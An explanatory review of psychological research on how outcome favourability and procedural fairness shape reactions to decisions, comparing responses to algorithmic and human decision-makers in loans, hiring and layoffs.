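# Outcome Favourability and Procedural Fairness in Reactions to Algorithmic and Human Decisions

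## What is the difference between a favourable outcome and a fair process?

People who receive a decision about themselves respond both to whether it went their way and to whether the decision-maker reached it fairly. Psychologists have studied these two influences for decades, at first to learn what made workers content with their wages and promotions. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen recount in *Morality and Justice* (2016) that the field turned from outcomes to procedures in the early 1980s. Software now makes or shapes many of the same decisions, and researchers have begun to run experiments on whether people judge an algorithm as they would a person in its place.

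Suppose a plumber asks her bank for a loan to replace her van, and the bank turns her down. The outcome is unfavourable because she did not get what she wanted. Whether she got what she deserved depends on her earnings and debts, and on what the bank does for other people with the same earnings and debts. Whether the process was fair depends on how the bank reached its decision. It may have checked her accounts with care, or it may have confused her with a former tenant at her address. It is a further question whether anyone treated her with respect and explained the refusal. Even if the bank had lent her the money, it could still have treated her disrespectfully, followed an unfair process or given her a loan she did not deserve.

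Outcome favourability is whether a decision gives the person affected what they wanted, so judging it requires only a preference. Outcome fairness, or distributive justice, is whether people get what they deserve by some standard, whether or not they like it. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed an early account of that standard, equity theory, in 1965. As Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) describe it in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, people compare the ratio of what they put in (effort, time) to what they get out (pay, promotion) with the same ratio for somebody else. Under equity theory, the plumber has grounds to call her refusal unfair if she learns that a neighbour with identical finances got a loan, but not if the bank turned the neighbour down too, though she may be just as disappointed.

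Equality and need are also possible standards for sharing things out, alongside equity. According to Skitka and colleagues, people rate equitable shares as fairer than equal or need-based ones when they have a market exchange in mind. Most people presumably see a bank loan this way, though perhaps not a grant from a hardship fund. The same chapter gives a good reason to distinguish favourability from outcome fairness. People become physically distressed when they get more than their due as well as when they get less, and they adjust how hard they work to restore the balance, so an overpaid worker has a favourable outcome but considers it unfair.

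Procedural fairness is whether people judge the decision-making process to be fair. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for it, including consistency and accuracy. Interpersonal justice concerns how politely and respectfully the bank treated the plumber, and informational justice concerns whether the bank explained its decision honestly and adequately.

### Colquitt's scale, and what it leaves out

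The organisational researcher Jason Colquitt published a questionnaire in 2001 that measures outcome fairness, procedural fairness, interpersonal justice and informational justice separately, and much of the later work uses the same four categories. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, apply them to decisions by AI, and use "perceived fairness" for how people feel about a decision, as opposed to whether it meets a normative standard. These questionnaires all record perceived fairness, so a plumber can rate a careful and even-handed bank as unfair, or a careless one as fair.

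Favourability is not one of the four dimensions of justice because, as Colquitt explains in *Organizational Justice*, people ask both "Was that good?" and "Was that fair?" about an event, and hundreds of studies have found the answers to be distinct.

Some researchers count fewer than four kinds of justice. Cropanzano and colleagues use three, combining respect and explanation as interactional justice, and some scholars go further and treat interpersonal treatment as part of the procedure. Skitka and colleagues conclude from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, that procedural and interactional justice overlap heavily but are still distinguishable. As an example, they note that people feel better treated when the decision-maker justifies the outcome, whatever procedure produced it. In one of those meta-analyses, *Justice at the millennium* (2001), Colquitt, Conlon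 and colleagues combined 183 studies and found that the kinds of justice are moderately to highly correlated, but that each helps predict overall fairness beyond what the others predict. When an experimental treatment raises ratings of procedural fairness, general approval may have raised the other ratings too, and a researcher who measured only procedural fairness could not tell.

The 2001 questionnaire is also limited at the bottom of its scale, because it measures how far a decision-maker followed the rules of justice but not how far they broke them (Colquitt et al., 2015). An applicant whom the bank ignored and one whom it insulted might therefore both choose the lowest score. This is awkward for research on refusals, where one would expect insults to occur.

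### Is "unfair" just a word for "I lost"?

A 2003 meta-analysis by Skitka, Winquist and Hutchinson found that outcome favourability (whether people get what they want) is empirically distinguishable from outcome fairness (whether they think the result is fair). *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) cites its finding that favourability explained 24% of the variance in satisfaction with a task but only 7% of the variance in organisational commitment, meaning people's attachment to their employer. Variance explained is the share of the differences between people that one can predict from a variable. For a single predictor it is the square of the correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.49 and 0.26.

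A favourable outcome and a fair process are different things, but people rate a process as fairer when the outcome favours them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn designers who test a system's fairness by asking its users. A survey of satisfied and dissatisfied customers also cannot show much about the process by itself, because the satisfied customers may have had a better process or may simply have got the outcome they wanted.

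"Outcome" can also mean how well a decision turned out, which is different from whether it favoured the applicant. Suppose the bank lends to the plumber and she defaults two years later. An auditor reviewing the file may think worse of the loan officer's judgement than if the plumber had repaid, although the officer knew exactly the same things in both cases. The plumber, when she got the loan, was reacting to whether the decision favoured her, and a loan she welcomed may turn out to be a mistake for everybody. Esch and colleagues describe an "outcome (favorability) bias", in which good results override people's evaluation of the procedure, and trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Raanan Lipshitz. Lipshitz, however, studied how success and failure affect the evaluation of decisions and of the people who make them, as in the auditor's case. His findings are therefore not evidence of how applicants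 react to refusals, even where both effects are called outcome bias.

Onlookers also care about fairness. Cropanzano and colleagues describe a theory by Robert Folger and Cropanzano in which people find an event unjust when it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the person responsible could have acted differently and, by some moral rule, should have. The moral rule explains why people get angry on behalf of strangers. But an onlooker has no loan at stake, so a study in which participants read about someone else being refused a loan measures their sense of fairness with most of the self-interest removed.

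### How to read a two-by-two experiment

To separate the influence of the outcome from that of the decision-maker, researchers vary both at random. Many use a vignette experiment, where participants read and rate a described situation whose details vary between participants. Researchers often vary the decision-maker label, so that some participants read that a loan officer decided and others that an algorithm did, while everything else stays the same. If they also vary whether the bank grants the loan, there are four versions, and each participant sees one. The averages below are invented fairness ratings from 1 (not at all fair) to 7 (completely fair).

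| | Loan granted | Loan refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decided | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Algorithm decided | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other. Here the main effect of the outcome is 5.7 minus 3.7, or 2.0 points, and that of the decision-maker is 5.0 minus 4.4, or 0.6 points in favour of the human. From these averages alone, one would conclude that the outcome matters about three times as much as who decided, and that people find humans somewhat fairer.

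The 0.6 is misleading because it matches neither group's gap. Among people who got the loan, the human's advantage is 5.8 minus 5.6, or 0.2 points. Among people who were refused, it is 4.2 minus 3.2, or 1 point. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps, 0.8 points. Comparing the effect of a refusal gives the same number, since a refusal lowers the human's score by 1.6 points and the algorithm's by 2.4. The arithmetic therefore can't distinguish between refusals making people harsher on algorithms and algorithms making people harsher on refusals, which are two descriptions of the same result.

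The older literature focused mainly on the interaction between the outcome and the fairness of the process, rather than between the outcome and the decision-maker. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes this interaction as one in which the process matters more when the outcome is bad than when it is good. The direction of this interaction can change with circumstances. In five studies of employees' trust in management, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that employees with high trust reacted especially badly when the outcome was unfavourable and the process unfair, whereas employees with low trust reacted especially well when the outcome was favourable and the process fair. A fair process therefore made more difference to trusting employees after bad news and to distrustful employees after good news. Reporting that outcome and process "interact" is incomplete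 without identifying which combination of the two stands out.

Two cautions apply to any interaction on a rating scale. People who got the loan may already give ratings so near the top of the scale that the decision-maker can make little difference, and this ceiling could account for part of the 0.8. Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. If each cell holds 100 people and ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 0.15 for either main effect but 0.30 for the interaction, because a main effect averages over pairs of cells and the interaction does not. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many people, so a small study that finds no interaction may have been too small to detect one.

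Most papers report such results as a regression, an equation that predicts the rating from the factors. A regression coefficient is the change in the average rating that goes with a one-unit change in one variable while the other variables in the equation stay fixed. If one codes the algorithm as 1 and the human as 0, and a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0, the table becomes:

rating = 5.8 − 0.2 × algorithm − 1.6 × refused − 0.8 × algorithm × refused

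For an algorithm that refuses the loan, this gives 5.8 − 0.2 − 1.6 − 0.8 = 3.2, as in the table. The coefficient of −0.2 is the algorithm's effect only among people who got the loan, the group coded 0, though it looks like the overall effect. If the researchers had coded the two conditions of each factor as −0.5 and +0.5, the same data would give −0.6 for the algorithm, which is the main effect. Readers therefore need to check the coding before comparing coefficients across papers.

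Researchers can assign the outcome in some studies but not in others. Wang and colleagues chose at random whether to tell workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace, that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a qualification. Esch and colleagues studied real allocations of topics in university courses. Their design was also two-by-two, but it varied the decision-maker label and whether students heard that the process was fair, and students rated how favourable their topic was. Random assignment supports a causal claim more strongly than a correlation between ratings of favourability and fairness does, since a student in a good mood might give high marks to both.

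The same study relied on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another, so a Bayes factor of 3 against an effect means that the data are three times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 75%, which leaves the question open. Esch and colleagues began in the summer term of 2023 and collected data until the Bayes factor for the decision-maker reached at least 3, for or against an effect, which took four semesters.

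The method is useful for this subject because it can give positive support to the absence of a difference between human and algorithm, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. But the researcher has to specify in advance what sizes of effect to expect if there is a difference. The wider the range of large effects the researcher allows for, the more easily a small observed difference will count as evidence of no difference.

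## Why does a fair process matter to people who lose?

People who lose tend to accept the loss more readily when they think the process was fair, even though its fairness doesn't reduce what they lost. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. They have proposed several explanations for it, based on how people react to human judges, managers and officials. Each explanation ties the effect to a different feature of the process. Software may change some of these features and not others, so it matters which explanation is right when software replaces an official.

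### Control over the case

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this research with experiments on how people prefer to settle disputes, collected in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. They distinguished process control, the power to choose and present the evidence, from decision control, the power to determine the result. *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories* (Greenberg, 1987) sorts procedures by who holds each power. In bargaining, the disputants keep both. In mediation, a third party runs the process but the disputants still decide. In arbitration, the disputants present their cases and the third party decides. In an autocratic procedure, the third party controls both. The plumber's application is close to autocratic, since she fills in the bank's form and the bank does the rest. Outcome control, the power to change or contest a decision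 after seeing it, would give her some decision control.

Thibaut and Walker give an instrumental explanation, in which process control is worth having because it leads to better results. People who cannot choose the verdict can still influence it through the evidence.

One of their experiments, described in Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book, put students through a simulated trial for business espionage. Some students believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent and some did not know. They heard a verdict after either an adversary trial, with opposing lawyers, or an inquisitorial one, in which the court controlled the evidence. Both the accused students and the observers favoured the adversary procedure. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when they could choose between procedures, although French and German courts work differently.

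Diamond and Zeisel objected that the two procedures differed more in the laboratory than in real courts. Lawyers in continental Europe also oppose each other and suggest evidence, whereas in some of the experiments the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties. This is a serious problem for using the results to choose between legal systems. It is less serious for the psychology, because exaggerating a difference is a sensible way to find out whether people care about it at all, though it doesn't show how much they care about smaller differences.

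Being wrongly found guilty is a harder test of the theory. In the 1980 experiment *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 male undergraduates faced a charge they knew was false. They had an adversary or a non-adversary trial and were then found guilty or innocent. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, the procedure and the verdict mostly had separate effects on the students' main ratings. Greenberg cites the same experiment as evidence that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say.

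### Being heard

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues named the fair process effect. It occurs when people are more satisfied with a decision because they had a voice, meaning a chance to put their case before the decision was made. Thibaut and Walker's account easily explains this if voice might change the decision, but people also seem to want a hearing for its own sake.

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes a programme New Jersey introduced in the 1980s that made non-binding arbitration compulsory for car-accident claims worth up to $15,000. The state hoped to reduce the number of trials, but few of these claims went to trial anyway, so the programme had no significant effect on that number. Instead, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% as people took up the offer of a hearing. In surveys, claimants and defendants both rated telling their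 side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. People may say this because wanting to win sounds greedy, but that is a less likely explanation for the fall in settlements, which is a change in behaviour.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated voice from control in a 1990 experiment. Some students could give their opinion about a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, which fits the instrumental account. But those who spoke when it was too late to change the target still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, which Thibaut and Walker's theory does not explain.

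Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler had already proposed an explanation, group value theory, in 1988. It holds that people get part of their identity and self-esteem from the groups and institutions they belong to, and that they take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing there. An official who listens shows applicants that they matter, even if the answer is no. On this view, people value a fair process for its own sake, and because they expect procedures to stay much the same, their treatment now also indicates how the group will regard them in future.

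Procedural fairness seems to matter to people with a lot at stake, not only to students with little to lose. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* reanalyses a study that followed defendants on serious criminal charges in three American cities, and suggests that procedural fairness had important effects on them. MacCoun adds that even people with long prison sentences are more satisfied when they see the decision-makers as honest and unbiased. These are correlations, however, and a defendant who has come to terms with his sentence may remember the judge more kindly.

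### First impressions of fairness

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind later developed with Kees van den Bos and others, starts from a dilemma. As Cropanzano and colleagues explain it, giving someone else authority helps people reach their goals but also exposes them to exploitation and rejection. People would like to know whether they can trust the authority, but they seldom have the information to tell. So they quickly form an overall impression of fairness from what they do know and use it in place of trust. That impression, which can be wrong, then guides how they interpret later events.

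If people form the impression early, the order in which they learn things should matter. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1997), in *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, tested this in two experiments that varied whether a procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favourable, and which of these facts participants learned first. Whichever fact came first had the stronger effect on their judgements of fairness.

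Brockner and Wiesenfeld give more detail from an earlier report by the same three researchers. Dutch students in these studies imagined applying for a coveted job or took an estimation test. When the students learned about the procedure before the outcome, its accuracy had a very large effect on those who lost and a smaller one on those who won. When they learned about the procedure after the outcome, its accuracy still affected the losers, though less, and had no effect on the winners.

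In ordinary life, people often learn the outcome before they learn how it was reached. The plumber's letter will probably open with the refusal, so she will already have formed an impression that could outweigh what she then reads about the bank's methods. But Cropanzano and colleagues report that people rely more on the process when they don't know what others received, and she is unlikely to know which of her neighbours got loans.

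### Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review

By the mid-1990s many researchers had measured reactions to the outcome and the process in the same study, though some had never tested whether the two interacted. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples for which this had been tested. Some samples came from laboratory experiments with random assignment, and others from surveys of employees after layoffs, pay freezes or smoking bans. Most were from the United States, with a few from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. They pooled studies of outcome favourability with studies of outcome fairness because the interaction took the same form in both.

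Studies usually found an outcome-by-process interaction, in which the process mattered more after a bad outcome. People reacted worst when they had both a bad outcome and an unfair process. In a 1993 experiment by Jerald Greenberg, 102 undergraduates did clerical work for pay and then had a chance to steal money. They stole most when they were underpaid and the experimenter had also set the pay on a poor basis or explained it without sympathy.

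*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity* (1994) covers people who had lost their jobs in layoffs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and workers who knew they would soon be laid off. In all three groups, those who thought the employer's procedures were unfair reacted worse the more severe they felt the consequences to be. Among those who thought the procedures were fair, perceived severity made no difference to their reactions.

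Brockner and Wiesenfeld also checked whether a ceiling on the rating scale could explain the pattern, and found one clear ceiling effect. In a simulated trial that Stephen LaTour published in 1978, students who won under an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, while those who lost under it averaged 1.45. But on another measure in the same experiment, the winners averaged only 5.25 and the interaction between outcome and procedure still appeared. Across the studies that reported averages, winners under an unfair procedure rarely averaged near the top of the scale.

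The review provides less evidence about how large or common the interaction is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to trust in management, so they report no average effect size. Their main table includes only studies with a significant interaction on at least one main measure. A footnote lists at least five studies that found no interaction and three where the outcome mattered more when the process was fair. Even a study in the table can offer weak support. In a survey of 79 employees whom a supervisor had disciplined, 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant. The pattern clearly recurs, but it won't necessarily appear in every sample.

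Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that bad news makes people look for reasons. People generally expect things to go well and expect others to treat them properly, so a refusal is both unpleasant and surprising. To make sense of it, they are likely to look at how the decision-maker reached it, which winners have less reason to do. An unfair process is also unpleasant and surprising, so it makes people pay closer attention to what they got. If this explanation is right, the interaction between outcome and process should be weaker among people who expected to lose or already knew the organisation to be unfair. The researchers offer this as speculation for others to test.

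The older theories fit under the same heading, and each specifies what people are looking for. According to group value theory, they look for signs of their standing in the group. On the instrumental view, they want to know whether they'll do better next time. One study in the review followed a manufacturing plant through a year-long pay freeze. Among employees who had attended workshops showing that managers had handled the freeze fairly, financial hardship was unrelated to trust in the company. These employees may have expected to do better later. That expectation can't explain the laboratory results, because a student who loses a simulated trial won't deal with the court again.

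According to Folger's referent cognitions theory, the forerunner of the fairness theory he developed with Cropanzano, people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and cannot justify the procedure that denied it to them. In 1983 Folger, Rosenfield and Robinson changed the rules of a task so that all 60 participants did badly. Half of them believed they would have done better under the old rules, and the rest believed they would not have. Those who believed they had missed out were angrier, but mainly when nobody had given them a good reason for the change.

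Since all these theories lead to the same interaction, finding it does little to show which of them is right.

### When a fair process hurts

A fair process also has a drawback for people who lose. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, argue that people hold the decision-maker responsible for the results of an unfair process and themselves responsible for the results of a fair one. If so, a fair process should protect the organisation's reputation with losers but make them think less of themselves.

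In one of four studies, 240 students imagined applying for a job and then completed a self-esteem questionnaire, on which higher scores mean higher self-esteem. Half learned whether the interview methods had given the committee an accurate impression of them, and the other half learned whether the committee's letter was respectful.

| | Got the job | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate interview methods | 4.38 | 3.28 |
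| Inaccurate interview methods | 3.77 | 3.51 |
| Respectful letter | 4.28 | 3.40 |
| Disrespectful letter | 3.92 | 3.34 |

Rejected students felt 0.23 points worse about themselves when the methods were accurate. This is the smaller part of the 0.84-point interaction in the top two rows. The other 0.61 points come from successful students, who took more pride in a job they had won on accurate evidence. Respectful treatment did not have this effect on rejected students, presumably because being treated politely doesn't imply that the committee's decision was right.

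A survey of 229 dental hygienists in Kentucky found both patterns. When hygienists thought the dentist's decisions were fair, their pay and other rewards were less strongly related to their commitment to the practice, but more strongly related to how highly they rated their own work. A single questionnaire cannot establish cause, but this one suggests that the two patterns are compatible, so a fair process could lead a rejected applicant to think better of the bank but worse of herself.

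### How much the process counts

Some of the best evidence that procedure matters comes from people with money at stake. MacCoun describes a study of litigants in American federal courts in nine states who had to go through arbitration but could reject the result. Whether they accepted the award was more strongly associated with how fair they rated the procedure (standardised coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

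Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, think that comparisons of this kind mislead. A rating of procedural fairness is the litigant's opinion, which the award may already have influenced. An authority controls the arrangement, such as whether people have a hearing, but not that opinion. Esaiasson and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the arrangement on perceived fairness, of perceived fairness on acceptance, and of the outcome on both.

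In one of 27 main experiments in Sweden, 312 adults approached at Gothenburg's central station read that their municipality would or would not ban religious symbols in schools, and that either a local referendum or expert administrators had made the decision. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by experts, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Multiplying the two gives an effect through fairness of 0.108, and adding the direct effect of −0.011 gives a total of 0.097. Getting the decision they wanted raised participants' acceptance by 0.323 directly and by 0.074 through perceived fairness, for a total of 0.397, about four times the effect of the referendum.

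Other experiments used real stakes. The researchers gave school classes an average of $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class decided. Esaiasson and colleagues summarise the outcome's effect on acceptance as about twice that of the decision-making arrangement. This understates their results, since the ratio is above two in 26 of the 27 experiments. Their median estimates are 0.34 for the outcome and 0.04 for the arrangement. A further experiment, with 1,001 randomly recruited Swedish adults and a proposed ban on begging, gave estimates of 0.42 and 0.02.

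The outcome also affected perceived fairness in 25 of the 27, which supports their suspicion about ratings. They found no sign that perceived fairness mattered more to the people who lost. This counts against Brockner and Wiesenfeld's interaction, at least for the decisions tested, which were public policies affecting many people together. Esaiasson and colleagues warn against generalising from policies to decisions about individuals, such as loan refusals. The result also depends on which procedures are compared. Letting citizens vote instead of leaving a matter to experts is a large change in politics, but neither arrangement is obviously unfair, whereas it is obviously unfair for a bank to mix up two people's files.

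Participants may also not have particularly wanted these arrangements. *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (2022), a summary from the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies, describes an experiment on the weedkiller glyphosate. Respondents were more willing to accept a hypothetical ruling against their own preference if it came from a procedure they supported, though people may find a ruling easier to accept in a survey than when it affects their local fields.

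The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that a fair procedure matters little to people who have a strong moral conviction about what the outcome should be. In 2000, she and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami and father in Cuba were fighting for custody of him. They surveyed the same people before federal agents removed the boy from the Miami house and again after the case ended. People's moral convictions about where he belonged predicted whether they thought the result was fair, while their earlier views of the procedure did little to predict it. Jaime Napier and Tyler have disputed Skitka's account. Even if it is right, most loan and job decisions would not involve such convictions, though decisions about asylum or welfare might.

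### If only the decision-maker changes

Applying these theories to an algorithm extends them beyond the cases they describe. Suppose the plumber's letter stays the same except for the label that identifies the decision-maker.

On Thibaut and Walker's theory, she should not care whether an officer or an algorithm decides, because she has as much control either way. She would prefer the officer only if she assumed that an algorithm could not take into account something she might have told a person.

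Under Lind and Tyler's theory, a loan applicant has a reason to care how the bank decides even if she gets the loan. She may take the use of an algorithm to mean that the bank did not think she was worth anyone's time. Her reaction should be stronger with an employer, whose opinion matters more to her than a lender's.

On Folger's account, whether a decision is labelled as an algorithm's or a human's should matter mainly after a refusal, and then only if the applicant can easily imagine the other decision-maker saying yes. An applicant who imagines a sympathetic officer will resent the algorithm, while one who has met prejudiced officers may resent a human's refusal more. On Brockner and Wiesenfeld's account, the gap between reactions to algorithms and to humans should also be larger among refused applicants, but it could favour either. If applicants believe that algorithms are more consistent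 and accurate, the algorithm's advantage should be larger after a refusal. According to Brockner and colleagues, the same belief should also make the refusal harder on their self-esteem, whereas they can dismiss a refusal from an algorithm they think is crude.

According to fairness heuristic theory, the label should matter most when she reads it before the result and knows nothing else about how the bank decides. Esaiasson and colleagues' results suggest that it will have a small effect compared with the refusal itself. On Skitka's account, it should matter least to people who believe the refusal is morally wrong.

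## How do algorithms and humans compare on Leventhal's six criteria?

The plumber learns from a decision-maker label who decided on her loan, but not how. If the label still changes how fair she thinks the decision was, she is presumably making assumptions about the process. She may assume that an algorithm treats every file the same way, or that a loan officer would have noticed something unusual about hers. Leventhal's six criteria are a good checklist for such assumptions. People tend to rate algorithms higher on some criteria and humans higher on others, so her overall judgement depends on which criteria matter most to her.

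### Leventhal's weights

Leventhal set out the criteria in a 1980 chapter, *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* He objected that equity theory recognised only one standard of fairness, ignored the procedure behind an allocation, and exaggerated how much people care about fairness.

In place of the single standard he proposed a weighted sum. People estimate what someone deserves under each of several rules, then combine the estimates according to how much each rule counts with them:

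deserved outcome = w₁ × (share by contribution) + w₂ × (share by need) + w₃ × (share by equality) + w₄ × (share by any other rule)

Suppose four warehouse workers share a bonus of $1,000. One of them did 40% of the work but needs the money least, so she would get $400 by contribution, $250 by equality and perhaps $100 by need. A colleague who gives these rules weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 will think she deserves $200 + $100 + $10, or $310. The weights depend on the situation. In Greenberg's description of the model, people see equal shares as fair when group harmony matters most, even if some members contributed more. If the colleague changes the weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to preserve harmony, the amount the colleague thinks she deserves falls to $265.

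Leventhal also expected self-interest to affect the weights, with people favouring the rules that benefit them, so that the hardest worker tends to stress contribution and a worker with four children tends to stress need. He doubted that people make such judgements all the time. Someone content with her outcome has little reason to ask how it was decided, which fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's later idea that bad outcomes prompt people to look for reasons.

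In *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 handbook chapter, Bobocel and Gosse explain that Leventhal did not expect people to weigh the six procedural criteria equally and thought the weights would vary with context. He was mostly speculating, because few people had studied procedures for sharing out rewards. Later evidence supports the criteria but does not settle their weights. In 1986, Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair. They mentioned two of Leventhal's criteria, consistent standards and the chance to appeal, along with two-way communication, which is not on his list. In the same year, Barrett-Howard and Tyler found that the relevance of each criterion depends on the relationship between the people involved, but researchers have not followed this up much.

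Most experiments on procedural fairness vary voice, which researchers usually count under representativeness. They have varied consistency and accuracy less often.

Leventhal also thought that people could apply the criteria at different stages of a decision, which complicates the comparison with algorithms. A hiring program might apply one formula to every applicant, and so decide consistently, even though its developers' preconceptions influenced their choice of data and formula. An applicant who thinks about the developers may rate the program lower on bias suppression than one who thinks only about the program.

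### Consistency and bias suppression

A procedure is consistent if the decision-maker applies it in the same way to different people and at different times. Laypeople may see algorithms as more consistent because they expect a program to treat two identical files identically, whereas a loan officer can be tired on a Friday afternoon or soften after a pleasant conversation. This expectation is not always right, since some programs include an element of chance and companies update them. *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) cites earlier evidence that people generally see robots and AI systems as consistent and reliable.

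Bias suppression means keeping the decision-maker's self-interest and "blind allegiance to narrow preconceptions" out of the decision. Claudy and colleagues measured a closely related concept, impartiality, in three experiments with online participants. In the first, 120 people imagined applying to two companies. At one, an experienced human-resources manager would decide by personal judgement, and at the other, an AI program would decide from large amounts of data. Participants rated which procedure was more impartial on a scale from −10 (the human one) to +10 (the AI one). The average was 4.18, clearly favouring the AI. But when asked who should decide about them, 92 of the 120 (76.7%) chose the manager.

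Participants' views of their chances of getting the job help to explain this. On a similar slider, the average answer was 2.68 points towards the human. One participant who preferred a person complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Among the 28 people who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it was less biased. Most participants seem to have thought that a manager's personal judgement would help them. But if both companies hire the same number of people, replacing software with a manager can't raise everyone's chances.

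The first experiment doesn't clearly separate bias suppression from consistency. Claudy and colleagues describe impartial procedures as ones applied consistently and without bias, and a participant moving the slider could have had either in mind. Participants also saw the two companies side by side, which probably made them think harder about the differences than an applicant dealing with only one company would.

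In the second experiment, 369 people chose between a human and an AI for decisions about hiring, a layoff, university admission and a loan. The researchers described the human as biased and the AI as impartial. For university admission, for example, the admissions officer preferred applicants of a certain race, gender, age or social class, and the AI used only academic qualifications. Participants learned that they had the characteristics the human preferred, that they lacked them, or that they could not know whether they had them.

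| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Unknown direction | 37% | 63% |

The pattern was similar for all four decisions. Self-interest explains much of it, but more than a third of the participants turned down a human who was biased in their favour. Some of them may have disliked getting a job through bias, while others may have been confident in their qualifications.

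The researchers stated that the AI was impartial, so this experiment tests what people do once they believe that. Outside the laboratory, applicants may have heard about programs that learned prejudice from old hiring records. Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask what participants thought of the people who set up the AI, and that nobody in their experiments stood to gain or lose a job.

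Evidence from workplaces suggests that bias suppression matters even to people who receive poor outcomes. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, cite a 1995 study in which suppressing bias made employees think their appraisals were fairer, although they received lower ratings. Newman and colleagues argue that, because of the accuracy criterion, people often don't see algorithms as fairer overall even when they see them as less biased.

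### Accuracy

Leventhal's accuracy criterion requires a decision-maker to use as much good information and informed opinion as possible. There is a strong case that algorithms meet it. Since Paul Meehl's work in 1954, researchers have repeatedly found that simple statistical models predict better than experts in areas such as psychiatric diagnosis, academic performance and hiring. But an applicant can believe that a formula is right on average and still think it leaves out something relevant about her.

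Newman and colleagues call this a belief in reductionism and divide it into two steps. People first think that an algorithm turns qualities into numbers and drops whatever it can't count, then conclude that it can't interpret the remaining facts in context. Something similar can happen without an algorithm. In earlier research that Newman and colleagues cite, job candidates reacted badly to structured recruitment when it made them feel like "a number". Structured recruitment is meant to be consistent, so an employer that becomes more consistent may seem less accurate.

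The researchers recruited 199 workers on Mechanical Turk for their first experiment. Each read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen the employees after considering "a variety of factors". Participants rated how fair the decision was and how much it took into account three qualitative factors (leadership skills, attitude toward clients and potential for productivity) and three quantitative ones (profitability, hours worked and client billing).

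| Average rating | Algorithm | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1 to 7) | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| Use of qualitative factors (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 5.43 |
| Use of quantitative factors (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.00 |
| Number of factors considered (1 to 20) | 7.46 | 5.98 |
| How typical the process is (0 to 100) | 38.04 | 66.76 |

Participants thought that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did and used quantitative factors just as much, but that it used qualitative factors less. Perceived use of qualitative factors was also more closely related to fairness. When Newman and colleagues used both kinds of factor to predict fairness ratings in one regression, the standardised coefficient was 0.50 for qualitative factors and 0.03 for quantitative ones. The algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs, although a sample of 199 could easily be too small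 to detect such a difference.

Newman and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the algorithm's effect on perceived fairness came from the belief that it neglected qualitative factors. The results suggested that this belief explained part of the effect, even after controlling for how typical each process seemed. But the researchers had randomly assigned only the decision-maker and the outcome, not the belief, so a general dislike of algorithms could have both lowered the fairness ratings and strengthened the belief.

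In their second experiment, the researchers also assigned the decision factors. They emailed the more than 13,000 employees of a large private university about a proposed new way of deciding on promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The proposal was believable because staff knew that human-resources changes were coming but not what they would be. The university did not adopt it. The analysis covers the 1,654 people who completed the survey. Each saw an organisational chart in which either an algorithm or a human-resources team made the decisions, and which listed either quantitative or qualitative factors.

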